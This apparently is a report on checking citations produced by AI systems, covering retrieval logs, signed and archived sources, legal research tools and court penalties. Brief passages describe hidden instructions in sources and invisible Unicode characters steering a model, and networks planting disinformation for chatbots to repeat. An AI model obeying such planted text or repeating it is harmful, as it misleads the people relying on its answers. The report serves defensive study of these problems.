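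An exact quotation may be real but irrelevant, and a checker can quote page 208 while omitting relevant text on page 210. Quotations do shorten the reviewer's work, however. RefVerifier, for example, opens the source at the highlighted passage, so a reviewer can judge a few sentences instead of searching a whole paper. Instructions hidden in a source are also less effective if a person sees the passage, although someone who controls the page can still state the false claim openly.

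Finally, a checker can decline to answer. Of the 132 sound citations missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 left 33 undecided, which is better than calling them false. But people must then check those citations themselves. RefVerifier could not obtain about two-thirds of the biomedical sources, so if it abstained whenever it lacked the source, it would leave most medical citations unchecked.

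## What would a record of what the model retrieved add?

A checker that starts from a finished answer has to find every source again, and it often fails. The system that wrote the answer had at least some of the source text when it wrote it. Its operator could keep a retrieval record of what the system fetched, when it fetched it, and which passage it linked to which claim. A reader could then start checking from the same text.

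### Retrieval in legal research tools

Retrieval without such a record does not make citations reliable. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products that search a legal database before they answer: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised Lexis+ AI as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

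The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam courses, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and incomplete if it was a refusal or cited nothing for its main points. Another grader rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85 percent of them (kappa 0.77).

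| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Practical Law ties with Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. The rates are also per answer, not per citation. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Practical Law's 175, so Westlaw's answers had more chances to contain a mistake.

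Most of the errors the researchers describe involve real sources. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about loan collateral to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.*, in which the court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented the rule in the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

### Have the products improved?

The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025, but the tests date from March to May 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover the companies' newer products, Protégé from LexisNexis and CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters.

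The largest later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), leaves them out too. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers from Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT to 200 research questions, without knowing which product had written each answer. All four products scored around 80 percent for accuracy and beat a group of lawyers working without AI. But Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and the companies that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) covers newer Westlaw and Lexis+ AI functions, but these compare the laws of all fifty states, which is a different task.

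Two papers from late 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* and *Commit or Abstain?*, still cite the 2024 rates. This suggests that nobody has published a comparable retest of the original three products.

Court cases show that newer tools still make such errors, but they don't show how often. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had drafted his briefs with CoCounsel. The briefs attributed three quotations to genuine authorities that did not contain them. In one brief, the lawyer also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld that sentence. An existence check would have passed all of these citations.

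### Letting code write the reference

Some designs give the model less to get wrong. Tay describes one in which the model never writes a reference at all. With the invented walking study, it would work like this:

1. The database gives each stored chunk of text its own identifier, such as K7Q2 for page 208 of Harrow and Lind.
2. A search returns the chunks that fit the question, and the model receives them with their identifiers.
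3. The model writes a sentence and puts K7Q2 after it. It writes nothing else about the source.
4. Ordinary code checks that K7Q2 is one of the retrieved chunks, and rejects the citation if it isn't.
5. The code replaces K7Q2 with the full reference from the database.

Because the model doesn't write the reference, it can't invent an author or title there, and the fourth step catches an invented identifier. The model can still attach K7Q2 to a sentence that page 208 does not support. The design also needs a collection of known documents with reliable records. Tay warns that a system searching the open web can't easily adopt this design.

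Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe Munin, an open-source assistant that a research group runs over its own collection of papers. When they tested it with 300 references to papers that did not exist, it produced no fabricated citation to the collection. But they warn that if the model has to supply a DOI to open a paper, it may invent one, and the invented DOI may belong to a different real paper. Munin would then read the wrong paper and quote it accurately, and no check would detect the error.

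They reduce this risk by letting the model look up a paper by title. Munin can also log any DOI that appears in neither the user's question nor an earlier search result, because the model may have made it up.

### Copied quotations and character positions

A model that types out a quotation may change the words. It is safer for the model to identify only the passage and for code to copy the words from the stored text. If a program had allowed only quotations copied this way into the draft, the three in *Farris* could not have appeared there.

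Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a working version. A developer supplies the documents, and the service splits them into sentences. The model uses a standard format to mark the sentences it cites, and code converts each mark into the quoted text and its location. In one example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The service returns the answer "green" with a citation to characters 0 to 20, which are the first sentence and the space after it.

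How exact the location is depends on the provider and the type of document:

| Interface | Location returned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, plain text | Start and end characters |
| Anthropic, PDF | Page range |
| Anthropic, text divided up by the developer | Range of blocks |
| Anthropic, web search | Address and title of the page, with an encrypted index |
| Amazon Bedrock, documents | Document number, with start and end characters |

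The Amazon entry comes from Strands Agents' *strands.types.citations*, which documents a software kit modelled on Amazon's interface. The web search entry comes from docs.rs' *claude-api 0.5.3*, which documents another developer's library for Claude. A web search citation includes the quoted words, but only Anthropic's server can use the encrypted index, so a reader cannot use it to recover the text the model saw if the page has since changed.

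Anthropic says the feature cites only documents and locations that the developer supplied. It does not guarantee a citation for every claim, and a prompt that demands only structured data may get few or none. It also cannot cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text. In a testimonial in Anthropic's launch announcement, a customer reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10 percent to 0. The customer combined two kinds of error and did not describe a test, but the design should eliminate invented sources.

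### A sample record

A retrieval record for the claim about walking and falls might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query | daily walking falls older adults trial |
| Time fetched | 14 October 2026, 09:12:31 UTC |
| Address | The journal's page for DOI 10.99999/nja.2019.204 |
| Amount read | Full text |
| Hash of fetched text | 7c1e…b93d (shortened) |
| Passage | Characters 41,210 to 41,278, on page 208 |
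| Quoted text | "Walkers over 70 had a quarter fewer falls than the comparison group." |
| Linked claim | "A daily half-hour walk cut falls among people over 70 by a quarter." |

The hash is a short string that code computes from the fetched text, and changing a single character of the text changes the hash. The fourth field, based on software by Fischer and colleagues, records whether the model read the source in full, as an abstract or as a snippet. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which seldom opened the documents it cited, most entries would be "snippet".

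The record helps with the six questions from the start of this report to very different degrees:

1. *Does the source exist?* The record shows that the system found a document at that address. A registry lookup would still be needed to confirm that the journal published it.
2. *Do its details match the reference?* A reader can compare the reference with the first page of the stored text.
3. *Is it the same version?* This is where the record adds most. A reader can compute the hash of the current text, and a match means that nothing has changed. If the hashes differ, the change may be trivial, and only a stored copy can show what it was.
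4. *Does it support the claim?* The record leaves that judgment to the reader or to an automated support check, but it leads them to the right sentence.
5. *Does it still stand?* The record contains nothing that happened after 14 October. If the journal later retracted the article, though, the provider could search its records for every answer that cited it and warn the users.
6. *Did the writer rely on it?* The record shows that the model had the passage available. It does not show that the passage made any difference.

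### A real passage can still mislead

Munin's reading program must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found nothing. Fischer and colleagues found that in about 9 percent of its positive answers, the program had quoted a real sentence but misread it.

A record that covers only the cited passages also doesn't show what evidence the system left out. The sample record omits the caveat on page 210 about frail people dropping out. If it listed every passage the model received, a reader could see whether the model received page 210 and left out the caveat, or never received the page. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a fair test of a legal claim has to consider the authorities a system omitted as well as those it cited.

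Munin keeps some of this evidence. It logs each paper its screening step discards and why. For long reports, it stores its notes in fixed fields, including the claim, the value, the unit, the supporting quotation and the question the note answers. Code can then detect when two papers give different values for the same question, without relying on a model to notice.

Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. In one answer, the rule came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its statements first and added citations in a second pass, leaving out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. If so, the tool left out the citations that readers most needed. A full record of the texts the model received would have included the Missouri case.

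### Did the cited passage affect the answer?

A record of events can't show whether an answer relied on the cited passage if the tool may have added its citations after writing the answer, as in the Westlaw example. To find out, someone has to change the passage and run the system again.

For the walking claim, an experimenter could edit page 208 to report a tenth fewer falls instead of a quarter. If the new answer gives a tenth, the passage determined the figure. If it still gives a quarter, the figure came from the model's memory or from another document. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the experimenter should run both versions several times. Deleting the passage is a weaker test, because another retrieved document may contain the same finding.

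Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with the Batman cartoon was of this general kind, but a single example can't show how often a citation and an answer don't match.

In a larger test, Fischer and colleagues took questions that Munin had answered correctly, withheld the whole paper containing the answer and asked again. Munin declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions with two versions of the Qwen model, and about eight in ten with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on having the paper. The test can't show whether they depended on the particular sentence cited, and the remaining answers may have come from memory or from other papers.

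The system's design made a large difference. In a separate test on 199 questions, the same model got 39 percent right without documents and 87 percent right within Munin, which lets it search repeatedly and read whole papers. A simpler design, which retrieved passages only once before the model answered, did worse than the model without documents. Compared with that design, about twice as many of the claims in Munin's answers traced back to a passage the model had read.

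### Which agent made the mistake?

Deep research systems usually divide their work among several agents, each a model with its own task. A searcher finds and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator writes the report. Any of these agents can change a fact or drop a citation.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used the logs of three open-source systems to find out where citation mistakes began. The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source entries on a public leaderboard in May 2026. The researchers took sentences from the final reports whose citations did not support them, and had GPT-5 mini trace each one backwards:

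1. Collect everything the orchestrator received, and look for passages that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator hallucinated.
2. If the sentence depends on passages that had no citation, the orchestrator relied on uncited input.
3. If the passages had citations, compare them with those on the sentence. The orchestrator may have dropped all of them or only some.
4. If the orchestrator made none of these mistakes, move back to the agent that wrote the passage and repeat the test. Stop at the first mistake or at the original web page.

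The logs contained the pages as the systems had fetched them, so the researchers didn't have to download them again and run into paywalls or changed text. They could also discard any cited URL that a system had never visited.

AI-Q adequately supported 59 percent of the sentences that needed a citation, MS-Agent 29 percent and TrajectoryKit 7 percent. The method traced 85 percent of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator. In separate tests of samples from each agent, however, 31 percent of the orchestrator's sentences were faulty, compared with 71 percent of the researcher agent's.

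Part of the explanation is that many of the faulty notes never reach the report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first mistake. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. So the 85 percent figure is a good guide to where a developer would first find a fault, but it probably understates the researcher's share.

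The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations rather than invented facts. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited its internal note numbers instead of source documents, an error that an identifier check could catch. TrajectoryKit runs on a smaller model, and its errors were mostly hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.

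When agents summarised one page at a time, between 1 and 15 percent of their sentences or extracts were faulty, compared with 62 percent when AI-Q's searcher summarised several pages together.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each repair raised the share of adequately supported sentences from about 65 percent to about 70 percent without making the reports worse. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

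The tracing is only moderately accurate. On 50 sentences that people also classified, its labels matched theirs 76 percent of the time, both for the type of error and for the absence of one. Developers can still use it to decide which agent to examine first, but its result for a single sentence is not reliable enough to treat as settled.

### Who keeps the record?

In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit first suspected AI because the lawyer had filed a document named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The court ordered him to hand over a copy of each authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how anyone had checked them. It had to rely largely on his account. If CoCounsel had given him a retrieval record with the draft, the court could have demanded that as well.

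An outsider with the record and the stored text can recompute the hash, copy out the passage at the given position and confirm that the quotation matches. They usually can't reproduce what the model did, because its output varies, the provider may have withdrawn that version, and the search index will have changed. Hirsch and colleagues could trace errors because their three systems were open-source, but they still had to write separate code to read each system's logs.

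Storage would cost little. Suppose a long report draws on 150 pages with 50 kilobytes of text each, or 7.5 megabytes. A million such reports a day would take up 7.5 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, storing one day's reports would cost $150 a month, and storing a full year's would cost about $55,000 a month. Storing only one copy of any page that several reports use would reduce the cost.

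Privacy is a harder problem. A patient's queries may reveal an illness, and a lawyer's may reveal the client's strategy. A provider can delete the records after a few months, but then nobody can use them to check an older report. Fischer and colleagues keep Munin's documents and models on the research group's own machines to avoid sending this material to an outside company.

A provider's copyright licence may let it read an article but not pass copies to its users. The provider could instead give users the quotation, its position and a hash of the file, and let those with a subscription check their own copies. That works only if both copies give the same text. A publisher's download stamp on a PDF would change the hash of the whole file, so the record should also include a hash of the passage alone.

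### Publishing fingerprints of the log

If only the provider holds the log, users have to trust that it hasn't altered an entry after a complaint. Publishing a fingerprint of the log would make such changes detectable without revealing anyone's queries:

1. The provider adds a long random number to each record and computes a hash. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short query and test the guess against the hash.
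2. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains for the whole day.
3. It publishes that final hash somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or the websites of several libraries.
4. In a dispute, it reveals the one record in question, the random number and the few other hashes needed to recompute the published one.

For a million records, the last step takes about 20 hashes. If anyone has changed the record since publication, the result will not match.

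The provider could still leave a record out. To prevent this, it could send each user the hash of their record along with the answer, and the user could later demand proof that the published fingerprint includes that record. A record that was false from the start is harder to detect. An independent archive's copy of the page, or a publisher's signature on it, could expose a false account of the page's contents. Neither would reveal a page that the model read but the provider never logged.

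## What would signed and fixed sources add?

A retrieval record is the AI provider's own account of what a page contained. A reader can check that account against a copy that the publisher has signed or an archive has kept.

### How a signature works

A digital signature is a number that a publisher computes from a document and a secret number called the private key. The publisher also gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. Real keys are very long, but small numbers can show the method.

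Suppose Harrow and Lind counted 120 falls in the comparison group and 90 among the walkers, and their journal signs these figures.

1. The journal writes the figures as one number, 12090, and computes a hash. In this toy version the hash is the remainder after dividing by 71, which is 20.
2. It raises 20 to the power of 43, its private key, divides by 85 and keeps the remainder, 75. This is the signature.
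3. A reader who receives the figures computes the hash again and gets 20.
4. The reader raises 75 to the power of 3, the public key, and divides by 85. The remainder is 20, which matches the hash, so the check passes.

Now somebody changes 90 to 60, so that walking seems to halve the number of falls. The figures become 12060 and the hash becomes 61. The signature still gives 20, so the check fails. The forger would need the signature for 61 to pass the check, and computing it requires the private key.

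But suppose there was never a trial, and the journal publishes 120 and 60 anyway. It signs the hash 61 and gets 71. A reader who raises 71 to the third power and divides by 85 is left with a remainder of 61, so the check passes. The signature shows that the figures came from the journal and have not changed since, but it is no evidence that anybody counted any falls.

The toy version is easy to cheat. The number 12161 has the same hash as 12090, and anyone who factors 85 into 5 and 17 can work out the private key. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, and real keys are too long to break by factoring.

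The reader also has to know that the public key belongs to the journal. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who holds the key and signs a certificate that names the holder. Another authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to a key that the reader's software already trusts. A guide from the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) compares this chain to a driver's licence issued to John Doe by a transportation department, which is part of the State of Iowa.

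### Signed laws

GPO signs PDFs of federal documents, including some that other agencies send it to sign. Adobe's free PDF reader checks the signature when someone opens the file. If the text has changed, a red X appears next to GPO's seal. GPO attests only that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO".

The seal alone does not prove that a document is authentic. GPO explains how to make a copy that allows highlighting and comments, but warns that the copy will still show the seal and will no longer have a signature. An AI system that extracts the text of a PDF also loses the signature, so its operator would have to check the signature before extraction.

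For state law, the usual model is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011), which each state can choose to adopt. It requires the publisher of official electronic law to give users a way, such as a signature, to confirm that their copy is unaltered. The law presumes that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes it has to prove otherwise. The presumption also covers authenticated law from other states with a similar act.

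States are still adopting it. The Montana Legislature passed its version in 2025, and the Arkansas Code's version took effect in January 2026. *UELMA Enactments*, a table from the American Association of Law Libraries, shows that California expected to spend $135,000 to $165,000 setting up its system and $40,000 to $70,000 a year running it, while Arizona expected no cost.

Both schemes catch altered copies of the law, but they leave large gaps in checking AI citations. The table's entries for Arizona, California and Colorado cover constitutions and statutes, plus agency rules in Colorado, but not court decisions, the legal sources chatbots are best known for inventing. A signature on a statute also remains valid after the legislature repeals it.

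### Content Credentials

The broadest signing scheme is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Content Credential is a signed record that accompanies a file and has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, for example that someone created or edited it. One assertion must tie the record to the file, usually with a hash. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature covers the whole record. C2PA also recommends a time-stamp from a trusted service to prove that the file existed at a given moment.

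A news publisher needs two signatures, one to identify the tool it used and one to identify itself. As of 2026, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, software accepts the tool's signature as trusted only if the tool has passed C2PA's tests. The publisher adds its own signature with a separate certificate. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has confirmed.

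C2PA began with images and reached text late. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that plain text documents could now carry credentials. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in the latest version:

- For a web page, the publisher puts the record, or a link to it, in the page's hidden header.
- For computer code and similar files, the publisher puts it in a comment.
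- For plain text, the publisher adds it to the end as a string of invisible characters, which people carry along when they copy and paste the whole text.

Encypher wrote this part of the standard and sells a signing service based on it. The invisible characters in the third method are variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of a visible character. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte of the record. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the committee that maintains Unicode that this use breaks its rules, although they thought it unlikely to interfere with searching. An AI provider may also have good reason to delete invisible characters, since they can hide instructions to a model.

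A newspaper could sign its web articles today, but few seem to. IPTC's July 2026 list of public implementations includes cameras, phones, editing software, AI generators, social networks and broadcasters' videos, but no news site that signs the text of its articles. Adoption is further along for pictures and video. According to IPTC, a Japanese broadcaster said at a meeting in Tokyo in October that it had been using the standard in production for a year.

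Few readers would see the signature. IPTC explains that browsers do not show credentials by default, so a reader needs an extension. LinkedIn puts a small pin on images with valid credentials but strips the credentials from the copy it displays, so a user has to find the original to check the image independently.

A valid credential rules out an altered article or one from an impostor. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

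### Identifiers that change with the text

A DOI keeps working when the publisher replaces the article behind it, whereas an identifier computed from the content stops matching as soon as the content changes. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, uses such identifiers for billions of files. Each begins with "swh:1:cnt:" and continues with a hash of the file. Nobody has to sign or register these identifiers. A reader can compute one from any copy of the file and compare it with the one in the citation. The citation can also include line numbers to point to a passage.

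This catches a wrong or altered version, but it doesn't show who wrote the file, and it doesn't help if every copy has disappeared. The hash function, SHA-1, is also old. In 2017 researchers made two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash, so a newer function would be safer for sources that someone might want to fake.

Web pages are harder to identify by hash than code, because a new advertisement or menu changes the hash even when the article is the same. The software would first have to extract the article's text, and do it identically every time.

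### Dated copies

An archive can keep a fixed copy of a page without the publisher's help. Perma.cc saves a copy when an author asks for one and returns a permanent address for the footnote. Zittrain and his co-authors described the service in their study of dead links in Supreme Court opinions, and its main users are courts and law journals. The Memento protocol lets software request from web archives the copy of a page closest to a given date, which suits AI reports that record when each page was fetched. Both protect against dead links and unannounced edits.

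The publisher doesn't sign these copies, so the reader has to trust the archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia banned links to Archive.today, one of the largest archives. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the site had been using its visitors' computers to attack Jani Patokallio's blog. Wikipedia's editors also found evidence that the operator had altered archived pages to discredit him. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reports that the altered pages were saved copies of another person's blog post that Patokallio had referred to.

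The ban had a drawback. In a discussion in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's newspaper, one editor argued that readers trust an article more when they can follow a link to the original source. Another agreed, and gave this as the reason for voting against an archive that tampers with its copies. A second archive's copy would have exposed the changes, and so would a hash published elsewhere on the day of capture, which takes very little money or effort.

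### Proving what a web server sent

A reader who saves a web page cannot prove to anyone else that the website sent it, even if the connection was secure. The server proves its identity at the start of an ordinary secure connection, but the server and the browser then protect the page with keys they both hold, so the reader could invent a page and protect it the same way.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, closes this gap by splitting the browser's half of the secret between the user and a third party, the notary, so neither can forge the server's reply alone. The notary signs a sealed record of the session without seeing the page, and the user can later reveal just the passage in question. An AI provider could use this method to prove that the text in its retrieval record came from the journal's website.

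The proof fails if the provider and the notary collude. A website can send one text to AI systems and another to people, and the proof covers only the version that was downloaded. Splitting the keys slows each download, and the method is still a niche tool, so it would suit a few disputed pages better than all 150 in a long report.

### An AI citation with a signed source

AI providers do not yet give readers much of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four vendors it covers, which include Amazon, Anthropic and Google, offers cryptographic proof of where retrieved documents came from.

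If the *Northern Journal of Ageing* signed its articles, the citation in the health article could carry the DOI, the journal's signature and certificate, a time-stamp, the address of an archived copy, and the position of the quoted sentence. Software on the reader's own computer could then do the following:

1. Download the archived copy, compute its hash and check the signature. This exposes any change to the text, whether the archive or the AI provider made it.
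2. Follow the chain of certificates to a list that the reader trusts. This exposes an impostor who signed with a different key.
3. Use the time-stamp to confirm that the certificate was valid when the journal signed. This exposes signatures made after the journal reported its key stolen.
4. Copy out characters 41,210 to 41,278 and compare them with the quotation. This exposes a misquotation.
5. Look up the DOI for a newer version or a retraction.

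The reader would no longer have to trust the AI provider on whether the source exists, which version it is and what it contains. This holds only if the software that checks the citation is independent of the provider, because a provider could mark any citation as verified.

The model would still choose the passage to cite, which is a weak point. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which models had to name the lines of a text that their answers came from. Roughly half of the passages they gave could not be verified as the source. The paper proposes searching for a small set of sentences in which removing any one would change the answer. A valid signature on the article would not solve this problem or show whether page 208 supports the claim about walking.

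### Unsigned pages, stolen keys and corrections

Hardly any web pages are signed, so a checker that rejected unsigned sources would reject almost every sound citation. Archived copies can partly make up for missing signatures. Signing would be useful long before it became common, because a few kinds of publisher, such as courts, legislatures and journals, account for many of the most important citations.

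The danger is that readers will treat a missing signature as a bad sign. The World Privacy Forum criticises C2PA because the absence of its metadata can count against content, but IPTC hopes that absence will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. For text, the World Privacy Forum has the better argument at present, because nearly all publishers leave their text unsigned, so a missing signature is no reason to distrust it.

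Revocation and time-stamps partly solve the problem of stolen keys. Suppose a thief copies the journal's private key on 3 March and the journal finds out on 10 March. The certificate authority revokes the certificate, and readers' software rejects anything signed after that. Articles time-stamped before 3 March remain valid, and the thief can't backdate a forgery because the time-stamp comes from someone else. Forgeries signed between those dates would pass until the journal discovered the theft, and the journal would then have to sort them from its real articles. Losing a key does less damage, because old signatures still work and the journal can get a new key for future ones.

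Someone also has to decide which publishers' signatures to accept. When IPTC (2024) launched its list of publishers, it stated that it checks only their identities. It will revoke a certificate if somebody steals the key, but never for editorial reasons. This rule is sensible, because otherwise IPTC would have to judge the journalism of every country, but it means that being on the list doesn't show that a publisher is accurate. Readers who want evidence of accuracy need a different list, such as a court's list of accepted legal publishers or a university library's list of accepted journals, which those institutions could keep themselves.

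Small publishers may have trouble getting onto any list. IPTC estimates that a publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects adding signatures to a newsroom's systems to cost more. In its policy for the first phase, IPTC limited the number of publishers and warned that its members might find it easier to prove their identity. By July 2026, any news publisher could apply with a short form, though IPTC still had to approve the application.

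Certificates for signing articles could be cheaper if they proved less. Websites can already get free certificates for secure connections, because an automatic check that the applicant controls the web address is enough. If signing certificates worked the same way, a blogger could afford one. A blogging service could also sign on behalf of its users. But readers would learn only which website an article came from, not who was behind it.

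A publisher can correct a signed article by issuing and signing a new version, and the old signature still matches the old text. C2PA's format lets the new record name the earlier version as its "parent". But the old copy doesn't point to the new one, so a reader who starts from the old copy needs a registry to find the correction, as with retractions.

### Planted sources and hijacked journals

All of these methods can deliver a false page intact. That page may be a planted source, published so that AI systems will find and repeat it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages and seem to attract few human readers. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers,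 and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

That was a hard test, because every question concerned a claim that the network was promoting. In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, researchers asked four chatbots different questions and got much lower figures. About 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. The researchers thought the chatbots used these sites mainly when reliable sources had little on the subject. If they are right, planting false claims works best on obscure questions, where readers are also least likely to notice them.

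The network could sign all its articles, and they would pass the five steps above. Signatures might still help if the certificates named the owner, since software could then count 150 matching articles as one source instead of 150. An owner willing to register 150 companies could avoid this.

Signatures should do more against hijacked journals, because these depend on impersonation. A fraudster copies a real journal's title and registration number onto a lookalike website and charges authors to publish there. Some of the articles reach respectable indexes. Anna Abalkina reported in 2023 that at least 67 hijacked journals had got into Scopus, a large commercial index, over about ten years.

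If the real journal's public key were in its registry record, every article on the lookalike site would fail the check. But software that accepts any valid certificate would pass those articles, because the fraudster can get a certificate for the lookalike's address. Some hijackers have taken over a journal's real web address after its owner forgot to renew it, and they could get a certificate for that address too.

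Readers have to decide whether to trust the signer, and signatures can make that easier over time. A publisher cannot plausibly disown an article it has signed, or quietly rewrite it after a complaint, so anyone can collect the publisher's signed articles and count how many turned out to be wrong.

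## Who would do the checking, pay for it and answer for errors?

Signatures and retrieval records help only if somebody uses them, and most people who get a cited answer from an AI system never open a source. The best evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, users clicked a source link in the summary on 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 percent. Without a summary, they clicked a search result on 15 percent.

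The true figure may be slightly higher than 1 percent, because Pew collected the summaries at least a week after the searches and recorded no more than three links from each. And many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no checking.

People say they click more often than that. In a 2026 survey covering 27 markets, 4 percent of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. Amy Ross Arguedas, who worked on the survey, explains in Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that the chatbot figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the figure is 42 percent, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that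 one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they clicked through to links. Ross Arguedas warns that people misremember such habits or give the answer that sounds better. Pew's records avoid that problem, but they cover a search page, not a chatbot.

### Trust without checking

Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random links taken from other people's questions. The researchers report that even the random links raised trust, though less than the relevant ones did. Five citations earned no more trust than one.

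Participants moved the mouse over a citation number to see its web address in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10 percent. The experiment counted this as checking, so participants must have read sources even less often. People who checked reported less trust in the answer, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or doubt made them check. The data are from March 2024. One of the main tests treats a person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

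Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12 percent. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but they opened few sources even though their task was to assess accuracy.

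A low click rate does less harm to a published article than to a chatbot's answer. If 1 percent of an article's 10,000 readers open a source, 100 people have looked at it, and one of them may report an error to the editor. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will. If even random links raise trust, AI providers also have little commercial reason to pay for better ones. So somebody other than the ordinary reader has to do most of the checking, or at least have a reason to.

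### The people who sign

US federal courts already make lawyers responsible for checking citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims have a basis in existing law. There is a strong case for leaving the duty with the signer, who chose the claim, should have read the cited decision and can compare the two. A court also doesn't have to find out whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a colleague or a typing error.

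The Supreme Court of Florida made the duty more explicit in *In re* (2026). Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing there, including people without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After giving notice and a hearing, a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Signers vouch for the grounds of their filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause has no such qualification. A signer who honestly believes that an invented case exists would therefore still be making a false representation, although the judge can decide not to impose a penalty. The court did not define "accurately cited", so it is less clear whether the phrase covers a real case cited for something it does not hold.

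Penalties for fake citations have grown. In April 2025, a New York magistrate judge said they usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By December, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners owed $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found their fake citations. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

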